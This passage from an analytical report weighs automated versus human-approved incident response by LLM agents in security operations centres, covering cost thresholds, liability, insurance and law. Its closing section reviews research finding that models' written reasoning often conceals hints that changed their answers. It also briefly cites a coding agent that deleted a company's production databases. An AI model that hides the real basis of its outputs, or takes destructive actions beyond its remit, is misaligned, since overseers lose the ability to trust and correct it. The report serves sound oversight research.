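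A SOC can lower D without improving its model by choosing a reversible action. Quarantining a file keeps a copy, whereas deleting it may not. Ending an account's sessions and requiring a new login disturbs an innocent traveller less than disabling the account until someone investigates. Reviewing actions soon afterwards also lowers D. If someone checks each lock within 15 minutes and reverses the wrong ones, D in the example might fall from $200 to $50, and the threshold from 3.8% to 1%. However, the milder action must still stop the attacker, and requiring a new login won't stop a thief who has the password and can pass the second check.

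### How much harm a delay allows

L grows with the length of the wait. In the account example, where p is 8.7% and D is $200, acting at once is better only if the delay would cost more than about $2,100. If a thief does $5,000 of damage in an hour at a steady rate, the break-even point comes after 25 minutes. For this action, a team is better off keeping the approval step if it answers requests in ten minutes, and dropping it if it takes an hour. The same company might keep the step during office hours, when an analyst is at her desk and a wrong lock interrupts someone's work, and drop it in the middle of the night.

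The damage from a break-in rises suddenly at certain steps, such as when an attacker reaches a second machine or starts copying data. Security companies that investigate break-ins measure how quickly attackers reach some of these steps.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. An analyst who approves a response within ten minutes would therefore often be in time, provided the alert comes early. Breakout time is counted from first access, so any delay before the alert and any time spent investigating leave less time to respond.

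To calculate L from breakout times, a CISO would need to know what share of attackers spread within five minutes, ten minutes and so on. CrowdStrike's announcement gives only the average and the record, along with one intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. A CISO can infer very little about the usual case from the 27-second record. No analyst could read the evidence and decide in 27 seconds, and an LLM agent that has to query several logs first might also be too late. Only a control already in place, or a simple rule that fires immediately, is sure to be quick enough.

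Even breakout time may be the wrong measure of how quickly to respond to a stolen account. The thief in the finance employee's mailbox doesn't need to reach a second machine, because the mail is already there. In the year to June 2026, CrowdStrike tracked two criminal groups that telephoned employees, pretended to be IT staff and took over their accounts. One group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, without moving to other systems or gaining further privileges. Intrusions that began with such calls doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Locking an account by mistake also does less harm, so the case for acting at once is strongest for stolen accounts.

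Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents. In the fastest cases, attackers took data out of the network 72 minutes after first gaining access. That is a quarter of the time in the previous year's report, so the earlier figure must have been close to five hours. The summary doesn't say how many cases count as the fastest. An hour is long enough to get approval if someone is on duty, but many teams have no one on duty at weekends.

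Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which might install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off takes seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's malware or connection during the break-in. The second group still has to log in and do its work, so the 22 seconds does not measure how fast an attack spreads. But defenders have lost the several hours in which a minor malware alert could wait, and Kutscher advises them to treat such alerts as urgent.

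The timescale is longer for software vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed for flaws with a public proof of concept (working code that shows how to use the flaw) came within 48 hours of that code's release. Although two days is very little time to test and install an update across a company, it gives a person plenty of time to approve one.

### Delay before anyone asks for approval

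L should include only the harm that occurs while a response waits for approval, because removing the approval step doesn't shorten any other part of the time between a break-in and a response.

The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, or how long an attacker remains in a network before detection, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. For espionage cases it was 122 days. In 48% of the investigations, someone outside the organisation noticed the attack first. If an attacker has been inside for two weeks, waiting another 20 minutes for an analyst's approval will rarely change the outcome, although it can if the attacker is just starting to encrypt the servers.

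These figures probably overstate how long detection usually takes. Companies call in Mandiant or Palo Alto Networks after something has gone badly wrong, so an intrusion that a SOC stopped in five minutes is unlikely to appear in the data. The breakout figures instead come from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who watch customers' networks continuously. Short breakout times and long dwell times can both be accurate, because some criminals move quickly while other attackers try to stay hidden.

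Palo Alto Networks found that investigations also cause delay. In many cases the evidence was in the logs from the start, but the security team had to piece it together from several disconnected products during the attack. An LLM that collects the records and summarizes them can shorten this work even if it has no permission to act. For example, if it cuts an investigation from 40 minutes to two and approval takes another five, the company saves 38 minutes while keeping the approval step. Removing that step would save five more.

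### From faster attackers to automatic response

Companies that measured attacks on their customers found that attackers moved faster in 2025 than in 2024. They go beyond these measurements when they attribute the speed to AI and conclude that defenders have to respond at a similar speed.

The first claim is plausible. Palo Alto Networks has seen attackers use AI to research targets, write phishing messages and scripts, and carry out parts of an attack. CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity from groups that use AI, but a group can run more attacks without running any of them faster. Neither company separates the effect of AI from other changes, such as the growing use of stolen passwords, which let attackers log in without having to break in. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority to basic human and systemic failures. AI has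 improved since then, and in August 2026 CrowdStrike expected the newest models to further shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. A CISO who sets L from the 2025 figures should expect to revise it upwards.

The second claim is an inference. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, says, "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." Palo Alto Networks wants SOCs to contain threats "at machine speed". Both companies sell products that promise this. To support the inference, they would need to compare losses at similar organisations with and without automatic response, and count the disruption from wrong actions. Their announcements contain no such comparison. A 29-minute breakout time gives a company reason to worry about L, but nobody can say whether acting at once is better without also knowing D and p.

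Palo Alto Networks' findings also suggest cheaper remedies. Configuration errors or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in more than 90% of its cases, and the company recommends removing unnecessary access so that one stolen account gives an attacker access to fewer systems. That reduces L for every later attack, however long approval takes.

Ransomware is the strongest case for acting at once on servers. Kutscher describes groups that delete backups and attack the software that runs a company's virtual machines, stopping all the machines together. An L of $100,000 for a production server could therefore be far too low. If one delayed response in twenty ended in a loss of $50 million, L would be at least $2.5 million, and the threshold for isolating the server would fall from 66.7% to 7.4%. A p of 8.7% would then justify even that expensive action.

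The result depends on the "one in twenty" figure, and a small change would reverse it. At one in thirty, the loss adds about $1.7 million to L, the threshold is close to 10%, and the company should wait for approval. A CISO can estimate D from past outages and help-desk records. But to estimate L, she has to judge how an attack would have gone if the response had come half an hour later, and few companies have had enough serious attacks to know.

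## Who answers for a wrong automated response?

An organisation as a whole bears the costs D and L, but the people who decide whether a model may act don't share them equally. A CISO could approve automatic locking because it saves the company money on average, then lose her job over one lock that goes badly wrong. One CISO, at a US company with fewer than 200 employees, asked Thurner and colleagues who is responsible for an LLM's mistake. The CISO added that customers hit by ransomware after such a mistake "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability."

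The question is hard to answer partly because "responsible" has at least four meanings. It can mean owning the decision to let the system act, explaining the action to a board or regulator, paying for the harm, or suffering a personal penalty such as dismissal or prosecution. Each of these can fall on a different person or company.

### The login case, party by party

Suppose the system wrongly disables the finance employee's account without anyone's approval, and the payment she misses costs her company a late fee. The table shows each party's usual position, though contracts and national law can change it.

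| Party | Owns the decision? | Explains it to whom? | Pays for the harm? | Personal penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | Only if she approved the lock | SOC manager | Rarely | Discipline at work |
| SOC manager | If she configured the automatic lock | CISO | Rarely | Discipline at work |
| CISO | If she permitted automatic locking | Board, sometimes a regulator | Rarely | Dismissal; legal action if she misleads others |
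| Employer | Yes, through its management | Regulator, customers, employee | Yes, in the first instance | Possible for directors under some EU rules |
| Product vendor | No, but it answers for its product | Customer, as far as the contract requires | Up to a cap, if at all | Unlikely |
| Model supplier | No | Product vendor | Seldom, as it may have no contract with the employer | Unlikely |

If an analyst had accepted the recommendation, she would be responsible for the decision, at least on paper. Without an approval step, responsibility moves up to the CISO or deputy who decided to let the model lock accounts of this kind, a policy that covers thousands of alerts rather than one. A security leader could hesitate for that reason even if she thought the model was more accurate than her analysts.

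The approval step doesn't necessarily make the analyst feel responsible, either. Some practitioners in the interviews thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. The analyst might then be formally responsible for a lock but regard it as the model's decision.

Neither of them is likely to pay the late fee. In Germany, where the employee in the example normally works, labour courts limit what an employer can recover from staff. An employee generally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss only for gross negligence or intent.

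In a draft profile from NIST, the US standards institute, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. Where AI defends a network, they want organisations to define who is responsible for actions such as automated blocking, and to identify the leaders who approve and oversee those actions and the policies behind them. They give both items the highest of three priority levels for AI-enabled defence.

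That advice leaves open whether someone must approve each action. Approval could mean a CISO signing off on automatic locking once or an analyst accepting a single lock. The draft recommends human checks together with confidence thresholds that indicate when an output is reliable enough to act on. It also lists automated lockdown among the possible uses of AI, so Megas and colleagues evidently don't think every action needs its own approval.

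The profile is voluntary and unfinished, so a CISO can adopt its advice now but can't claim to comply with a finished standard. NIST warned in the December 2025 version that the profile could change significantly. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". By then NIST had also replaced "artificial intelligence" in the profile's name with "super intelligence".

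### What vendors accept in their contracts

An employer that wants its vendor to pay for a wrong automated response has to start from the contract. BT, the British telecoms company, sells a managed service built on CrowdStrike's Falcon software and can quarantine a customer's machines as part of it. The customer signs a policy document listing the machines on which BT may act automatically. Unless the customer has told BT to exclude a machine, BT accepts no responsibility for the effect of an automatic action on that machine or the wider network. The customer must also repair a quarantined machine and confirm the repair before BT reconnects it.

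These terms date from 2024 or earlier and don't specifically address generative AI, but the same clause could cover an LLM's decision. If BT wrongly isolated the production server in the earlier example, the customer would bear the $200,000 loss unless it had excluded that server. Signing the document is much like approving a playbook, because the customer accepts a class of actions in advance. A CISO who signs without checking which servers the business can't do without also accepts the loss if BT wrongly isolates one of them.

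The company that supplies the underlying model is one step further from the employer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs suited their purpose, including whether a person should review them first. The terms also capped most liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. In the login case, Anthropic's customer would probably be the company that makes the security product. That company would need a similar clause in its own contracts to make the employer responsible for evaluating outputs.

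Such a cap makes little difference for a wrongly locked account, because a $200 loss is too small to sue over, but it matters a great deal for a server. If the employer pays its vendor $60,000 a year and the cap equals a year's fees, the employer can recover at most $60,000 of a $200,000 loss. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor never promised that the outputs would be correct.

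A security vendor's contract may cap its liability far below a customer's losses. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta's lawsuit included a claim of gross negligence because such caps often don't apply to it, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the claims proceed. An airline could face the same argument about the cap if its LLM agent isolated thousands of healthy machines, although an AI model didn't cause the 2024 outage.

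### Which insurance policy pays

Insurance could cover losses that the vendor doesn't. Insurers are withdrawing AI cover from some kinds of policy and confirming it in others, so an employer has to know which policy would apply to a wrong response.

General liability insurance covers businesses against claims of injury, property damage and offenses such as defamation. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions written by ISO, which drafts much of the industry's wording. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage caused by products or completed work.

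These exclusions would change little in the login case, because general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover a purely financial loss like a late fee. They could matter to a hospital if its system isolated a server used for patient monitoring and a patient was harmed, because an insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that older policies often covered such claims only because they didn't mention AI, and that insurers are now replacing this "silent" cover with exclusions or narrower terms.

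Insurers have permission to use more AI exclusions than they are known to have used. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that insurers are filing more requests with state regulators, but that how widely they apply the new wording may not be clear until policies come up for renewal. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's draft would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would apply to almost any modern security product. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

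Two other kinds of policy matter more to the people and companies in the table. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when someone sues a company's managers personally, and errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a firm's professional mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that large insurers have sought AI exclusions for both, including some that would bar any claim involving AI. An exclusion in the D&O policy could leave a CISO to pay for her own legal defence. An exclusion in a managed security provider's E&O policy would also affect its customers, because a small provider without insurance may be unable to pay what it owes them.

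Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Reuters' August 2026 article *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. The article drew on eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

But a wrong automated response may not count as a cyber incident. Most cyber insurance policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, and a system that locks out an innocent employee is using access its owner gave it. Reuters reports that when an agent acting as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may class it as a non-cyber event. Infosecurity Magazine describes the same problem with a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. The agent had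 valid credentials, and no attacker had broken in to trigger the policy.

Cyber insurance can give a CISO an incentive to require human approval for responses. If ransomware gets through while a response waits for approval, a cyber policy is likely to apply because an intruder caused the loss. If the system isolates the wrong servers without waiting for approval, the insurer can more easily refuse the claim. Some cyber policies also cover accidental outages, so the strength of this incentive depends on the CISO's own policy.

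Even a policy that covers AI may pay less than its full limit for an AI claim. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for such a claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once, as a fault in a shared model probably would. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one fault.

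Insurers don't yet agree on which policies should cover such losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that lists four ways AI can cause a loss, including a defective output that harms a third party. Each triggers different policies, according to the report, but it doesn't specify which part of a company's insurance would pay.

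Erin Kenneally is more pessimistic than the executives Reuters quoted. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that she thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if the problem looks urgent. Both accounts could be accurate, because the exclusions are concentrated in liability policies and Reuters asked about cyber policies.

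### What the law requires

The EU practitioners in the interviews disagreed about the law, while US participants were much less concerned about it. One EU analyst was convinced that no regulations existed "at all", but an EU engineer called regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation with LLMs. Both were wrong, since several EU laws bear on automatic responses but none of those below bans them outright.

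| Law | Whom or what it covers | Status | Main duty or right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 20 | Management of "essential" and "important" entities, mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | National laws were due by October 2024; many countries were late | Management approves and oversees security measures and can be held liable for breaches |
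| DORA, Article 5 | Management of banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Management bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Applies since May 2018; the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions |
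| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | In force since 2024; an amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | Effective human oversight |
| California AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm | Applies since 1 January 2026 | They can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously |

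**NIS2 and DORA** make the people who run an organisation responsible for its security. If the finance employee worked for an energy company, its management would have to approve the company's security measures, including how it handles incidents. Article 20 of NIS2 doesn't require anyone to approve each response, so management could approve a policy of automatic locking. For essential entities, countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 20 isn't aimed at a CISO outside the management body, although she would probably write the policy that management approves.

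A wrong response can also count as an incident under NIS2, whose definition includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, even if no attacker is involved. If an automatic isolation severely disrupted the energy company's service, the company might have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

DORA is harder still to reconcile with the "showstopper" view. Article 9 expressly mentions that a financial firm may use automated mechanisms to isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, so a bank couldn't satisfy its supervisor by explaining that the vendor's model had made the decision.

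Automatically locking an employee out is a solely automated decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if the effect on her is significant enough. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, this depends on how much the decision affects her circumstances, behaviour or choices, and for how long. Losing email for an hour is very unlikely to qualify, but losing access to paid work for two weeks might.

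In the closest case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud fell under Article 22. The drivers had lost their income from the platform, and the court found that Uber hadn't shown that human involvement in the decisions was much more than symbolic. An approval step therefore wouldn't exempt a decision from the article if the analyst accepted every recommendation without considering it.

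The article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that she has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let her reach a human, give her side and contest the decision. A help desk authorised to unlock accounts would do much to meet that duty, and would shorten the disruption from a mistaken lock.

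The AI Act mostly leaves security tools out of its high-risk category. The category includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But under a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only investigates alerts and locks accounts would therefore normally fall outside Articles 14 and 26.

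A tool that monitors employees could still be high-risk, because the same list includes AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or to make decisions about ending their employment. Suppose the system in the login case also scored staff as possible insider threats and sent the scores to the personnel department. Its provider would have to design it so that people could understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The employer would have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on this list and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products.

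Even then, Article 14 would require effective oversight, which doesn't necessarily mean a person approves every action. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, with some exceptions.

Under **California's AB 316**, if an automated system blocks a business partner's domain by mistake and the partner sues in California, neither the company nor the vendor can defend itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Both can still argue that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the partner was partly at fault. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation or set how the company and the vendor should divide any compensation owed.

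The CISO's question has a clearer answer for outsiders than it seems, because regulators and injured customers can usually hold the organisation that used the system responsible, and in parts of the EU its management. Inside the organisation, a board can assign responsibility for the decision in writing. Gartner was probably right that accountability holds leaders back. Where the only problem is that nobody has assigned it, a company can fix that without a better model, although it is harder to find someone willing to accept the responsibility.

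### What CISOs have been pursued for

Two US cases explain much of the fear of personal penalties, although neither concerned an AI response. Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged for the hackers to be paid $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

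In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, and the Commission alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the Commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

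Both cases concerned what security leaders told others or hid from them. The authorities didn't pursue either man for isolating the wrong server or responding too slowly. A CISO's situation would be closer to theirs if she assured investors that a person reviews every account lock when the system actually locks accounts without review. Dismissal is probably a more common penalty than prosecution, but it seldom leaves a public record, so nobody can say how often CISOs have lost their jobs over a response that went wrong.

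### Does blame favour waiting?

When an automated tool wrongly locks someone out, it is clear who was affected and exactly when, and a log entry identifies the tool. When a response comes 20 minutes late, the attacker did the damage, and it is hard to tell how much a faster response would have prevented. People also tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A leader who wants to avoid blame might prefer to wait even when acting would be better for the company.

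The earlier formula can express this. Let a be the share of the disruption D for which the CISO expects to answer if the system acts wrongly, and b the share of the delay's harm L for which she expects to answer if it waits. For her personally, acting at once is better when

p > aD/(aD + bL).

If a and b are equal, this is the company's own threshold. In the account example, D was $200, L was $5,000 and the threshold was 3.8%. If the CISO expects to answer for every wrong lock in full but for only a tenth of the harm from delay, her threshold rises to 28.6%. With an 8.7% chance that a flagged case is real, the company gains from locking accounts automatically, while she is safer requiring approval.

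But leaders also answer for failing to act. DORA requires financial firms to activate their containment plans without delay. In October 2025 the UK's data protection regulator fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita's systems had raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to quarantine the infected machine, against its own target of one hour.

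The timestamps let the regulator attribute the delay precisely, so a late response isn't always harder to blame on someone than a wrong one. But 58 hours is a far more obvious failure than a 20-minute wait for approval, and the regulator fined the company. The case gives boards a reason to care about slow responses, but it doesn't show that a CISO would face consequences for an ordinary delay.

The participants in Thurner's study were most afraid of missing an attack, which also complicates the argument. If blame simply favoured inaction, they should worry most about visible outages. The CISO who asked who is responsible gave the example of customers encrypted by ransomware, not of an employee locked out. That example still involves an LLM that made a mistake, and the mistake is as easy to attribute to the tool as wrongly locking someone out. Leaders may fear answering for having trusted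 a model, whichever way it errs, more than they fear action itself. Waiting for an analyst to read the evidence carries less of that risk.

No one appears to have measured a or b in a real company, so the size of the effect is a guess. In the account example, if the CISO still answers in full for every wrong lock, her interests match the company's once she expects to answer for about 42% of the harm from delay. A board could raise that share by asking, after each confirmed attack, how long the response waited for approval and what the attacker did in the meantime. It could also lower a by approving the locking policy and accepting in advance that some locks will be wrong.

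## Can a model's output be explained?

A CISO who has to answer for a wrongly locked account must explain why the system locked it. She can usually show which records the LLM retrieved, and with some effort she can find out which of them its recommendation depended on. But with today's methods she can't show how a commercial model got from the records to the recommendation.

Explaining a response and documenting it are often separate problems, because people use the word "explanation" for at least four different things. D'Hoinne and Litan seemed to treat the two as linked when they wrote of an inability to "explain and document" a response.

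| Kind of explanation | Where it comes from | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence log | The software around the model stores each query and the records that came back | What information the model received | Whether the model used any of it |
| Stated reasons | The model writes them, before or after its recommendation | Claims about the case that an analyst can check | Whether those reasons determined the recommendation |
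| Input test | An engineer changes or removes inputs and runs the case again | Which inputs the recommendation depends on in this case | How the model combines them, and what it would do in other cases |
| Account of the computation | Researchers measure and alter the numbers inside the model while it runs | Which internal steps affect the answer | For a large commercial model working on a real alert, almost everything so far |

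In the login case, the log might show that the agent retrieved the sign-in records, the device list and the mailbox rules. The model then recommends disabling the account, citing the impossible travel time and an unknown device but not the rule that forwards mail to an outside address. The log shows that the model received the rule, but not whether the rule affected the recommendation.

Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed saw the lack of explanations as a serious problem. One analyst said people in security used to be able to explain each conclusion, but now it was "I got from A to B and that's it". An engineer in a critical environment wanted reasons and sources to check the facts. But the analyst warned that source citations are "not always reliable", and another engineer had seen LLMs give sound reasoning for wrong answers.

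Part of this disagreement can be resolved by specifying whether the model or the software produces the citation. If the model produces it, the citation is part of the explanation it generates and may refer to a record that doesn't exist. If the software adds a link from its own query log, the record is real but may be irrelevant. A convincing explanation can also make the person approving the action less careful, which is a problem with the approval process rather than the model.

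### Removing inputs from the login case

To find out whether the device mattered, an engineer can remove the device field and run the case again. She has to use stored records, because a live agent could look up the device again. If the model still recommends disabling the account, the device was not necessary to the recommendation, though it may have been enough by itself to produce it.

Suppose the model recommends disabling an account whenever it finds an unknown device or a forwarding rule to an outside address, regardless of travel time. An engineer who doesn't know this tries every combination of the three inputs.

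| Inputs left in the case | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Travel time, device and forwarding rule | Disable |
| Travel time and device | Disable |
| Travel time and forwarding rule | Disable |
| Device and forwarding rule | Disable |
| Device only | Disable |
| Forwarding rule only | Disable |
| Travel time only | Leave alone |
| None of the three | Leave alone |

Removing one input at a time never changes the recommendation, so if the engineer stopped there, she might conclude that none of the three mattered. Testing the other combinations shows that either the device or the forwarding rule was enough on its own to produce the recommendation. The model's stated reasons were therefore half right, because they included travel time, which had no effect, and left out the forwarding rule.

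Testing every combination of three inputs takes only eight runs, but testing every combination of 20 takes more than a million. In practice, engineers have to test groups of inputs, such as everything the model cited as evidence.

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to class messages as normal or critical. The messages were in Modbus, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. Each was a string of six short fields, such as its direction and length. In a second call, the same model had to quote the fields that supported its decision.

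When the researchers kept only the quoted fields, the decision stayed the same in 95.6% of cases. When they removed only those fields, it changed in 73.2%. The quoted evidence was necessary for 95.3% of the "critical" decisions but only 44.2% of the "normal" ones. That difference makes sense if the model treats a message as normal unless something looks suspicious.

The model was much worse at predicting its own behaviour. Kong and colleagues asked it to name one change to a message that would reverse its decision, and the change it named worked only 23.4% of the time. A SOC case is much harder to test than a six-field message. Even with six fields, removing three leaves an odd-looking message, and the model may react to its odd appearance rather than to the missing evidence.

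The same problem arises in the login case, because a model might treat a missing device record as suspicious. The engineer could instead replace the unknown device with the employee's registered laptop. This slightly different test shows whether a familiar device would have changed the recommendation.

She can also test a reason the model gives for rejecting an innocent explanation. If it writes that it ruled out a business trip because there was no travel request, she can add one and run the case again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applied this method to questions about films and people. Small open models chose between short profiles and stated what a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

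Three of the models switched to the rejected profile when given the missing fact, but not when given the irrelevant sentence, about 3.6 times as often as they did the reverse. A test on three other models didn't confirm this. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one the model hadn't mentioned. An engineer who adds a travel request should therefore also try adding an irrelevant record in the same place.

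Comparing a model's stated reasons with its input can show that some are false. In about 32% of the specific complaints Rastogi examined, the model's output listed a fact as missing from a profile that contained it. An analyst in a SOC could catch such a mistake by reading the evidence log.

### When the same case gives different answers

LLMs usually choose each word partly at random, so they can make different recommendations from the same records. For this reason, a red teamer in the interviews objected to LLMs raising alarms: "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms."

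Randomness also complicates the input test. Suppose the model recommends disabling the account in 90% of runs with the full records. If the engineer removes the device from the records, runs the case once and gets "leave alone", she can't tell whether the device mattered, because one run in ten gives a different answer even when she changes nothing.

She needs to run both versions repeatedly. Suppose the model recommends disabling the account in 18 of 20 runs with the device and 12 of 20 without it. If the device had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The difference therefore suggests that the device affects the recommendation, but isn't conclusive. With 20 runs for each of the eight combinations, even this small example takes 160 runs.

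The usual way to reduce variation is to make the model always choose the most probable next word. Kong and colleagues used this setting, as did Rastogi. When Rastogi's models answered 1,264 unchanged questions again, none of their choices changed. But if the vendor's product allows more randomness, or the vendor later replaces the model, the system the engineer tested isn't quite the one in use.

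### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses a common distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, while a plausible one sounds reasonable to people but may not be accurate. An analyst reading a summary of the login case can judge whether it is plausible, but can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

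Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. When further training made the models exploit hints more often, their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

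Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions on subjects from school to graduate level, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints added as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another LLM judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with results for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The models acknowledged a hint least often, only 35.5% of the time, when the hint was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A SOC ticket can contain a similar hint, such as an earlier verdict from another tool. The model might adopt that verdict and then justify it with the travel time and the device. This is an inference from exam questions, but an engineer could test it by removing the earlier verdict from the ticket and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

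Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A SOC analyst who reads only a product's final summary would miss what appears only in the longer reasoning. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but they may simply have had little reason to discuss the hint again at the end, because the instructions asked them to select an answer. A security agent that has to justify its recommendation might mention more.

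These percentages also depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case failing to mention the hint wasn't unfaithful.

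Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. In the login example, a model that cites the unknown device should be less likely to recommend disabling the account when the employee uses her registered laptop.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases covered subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Five other LLMs predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without its explanation of the first case and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

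G = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, G is 25%, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors.

Explanations helped for every model, with G between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, including those from stronger models. A model's stated reasons therefore seem to contain some information about its decision process that an outside observer would miss.

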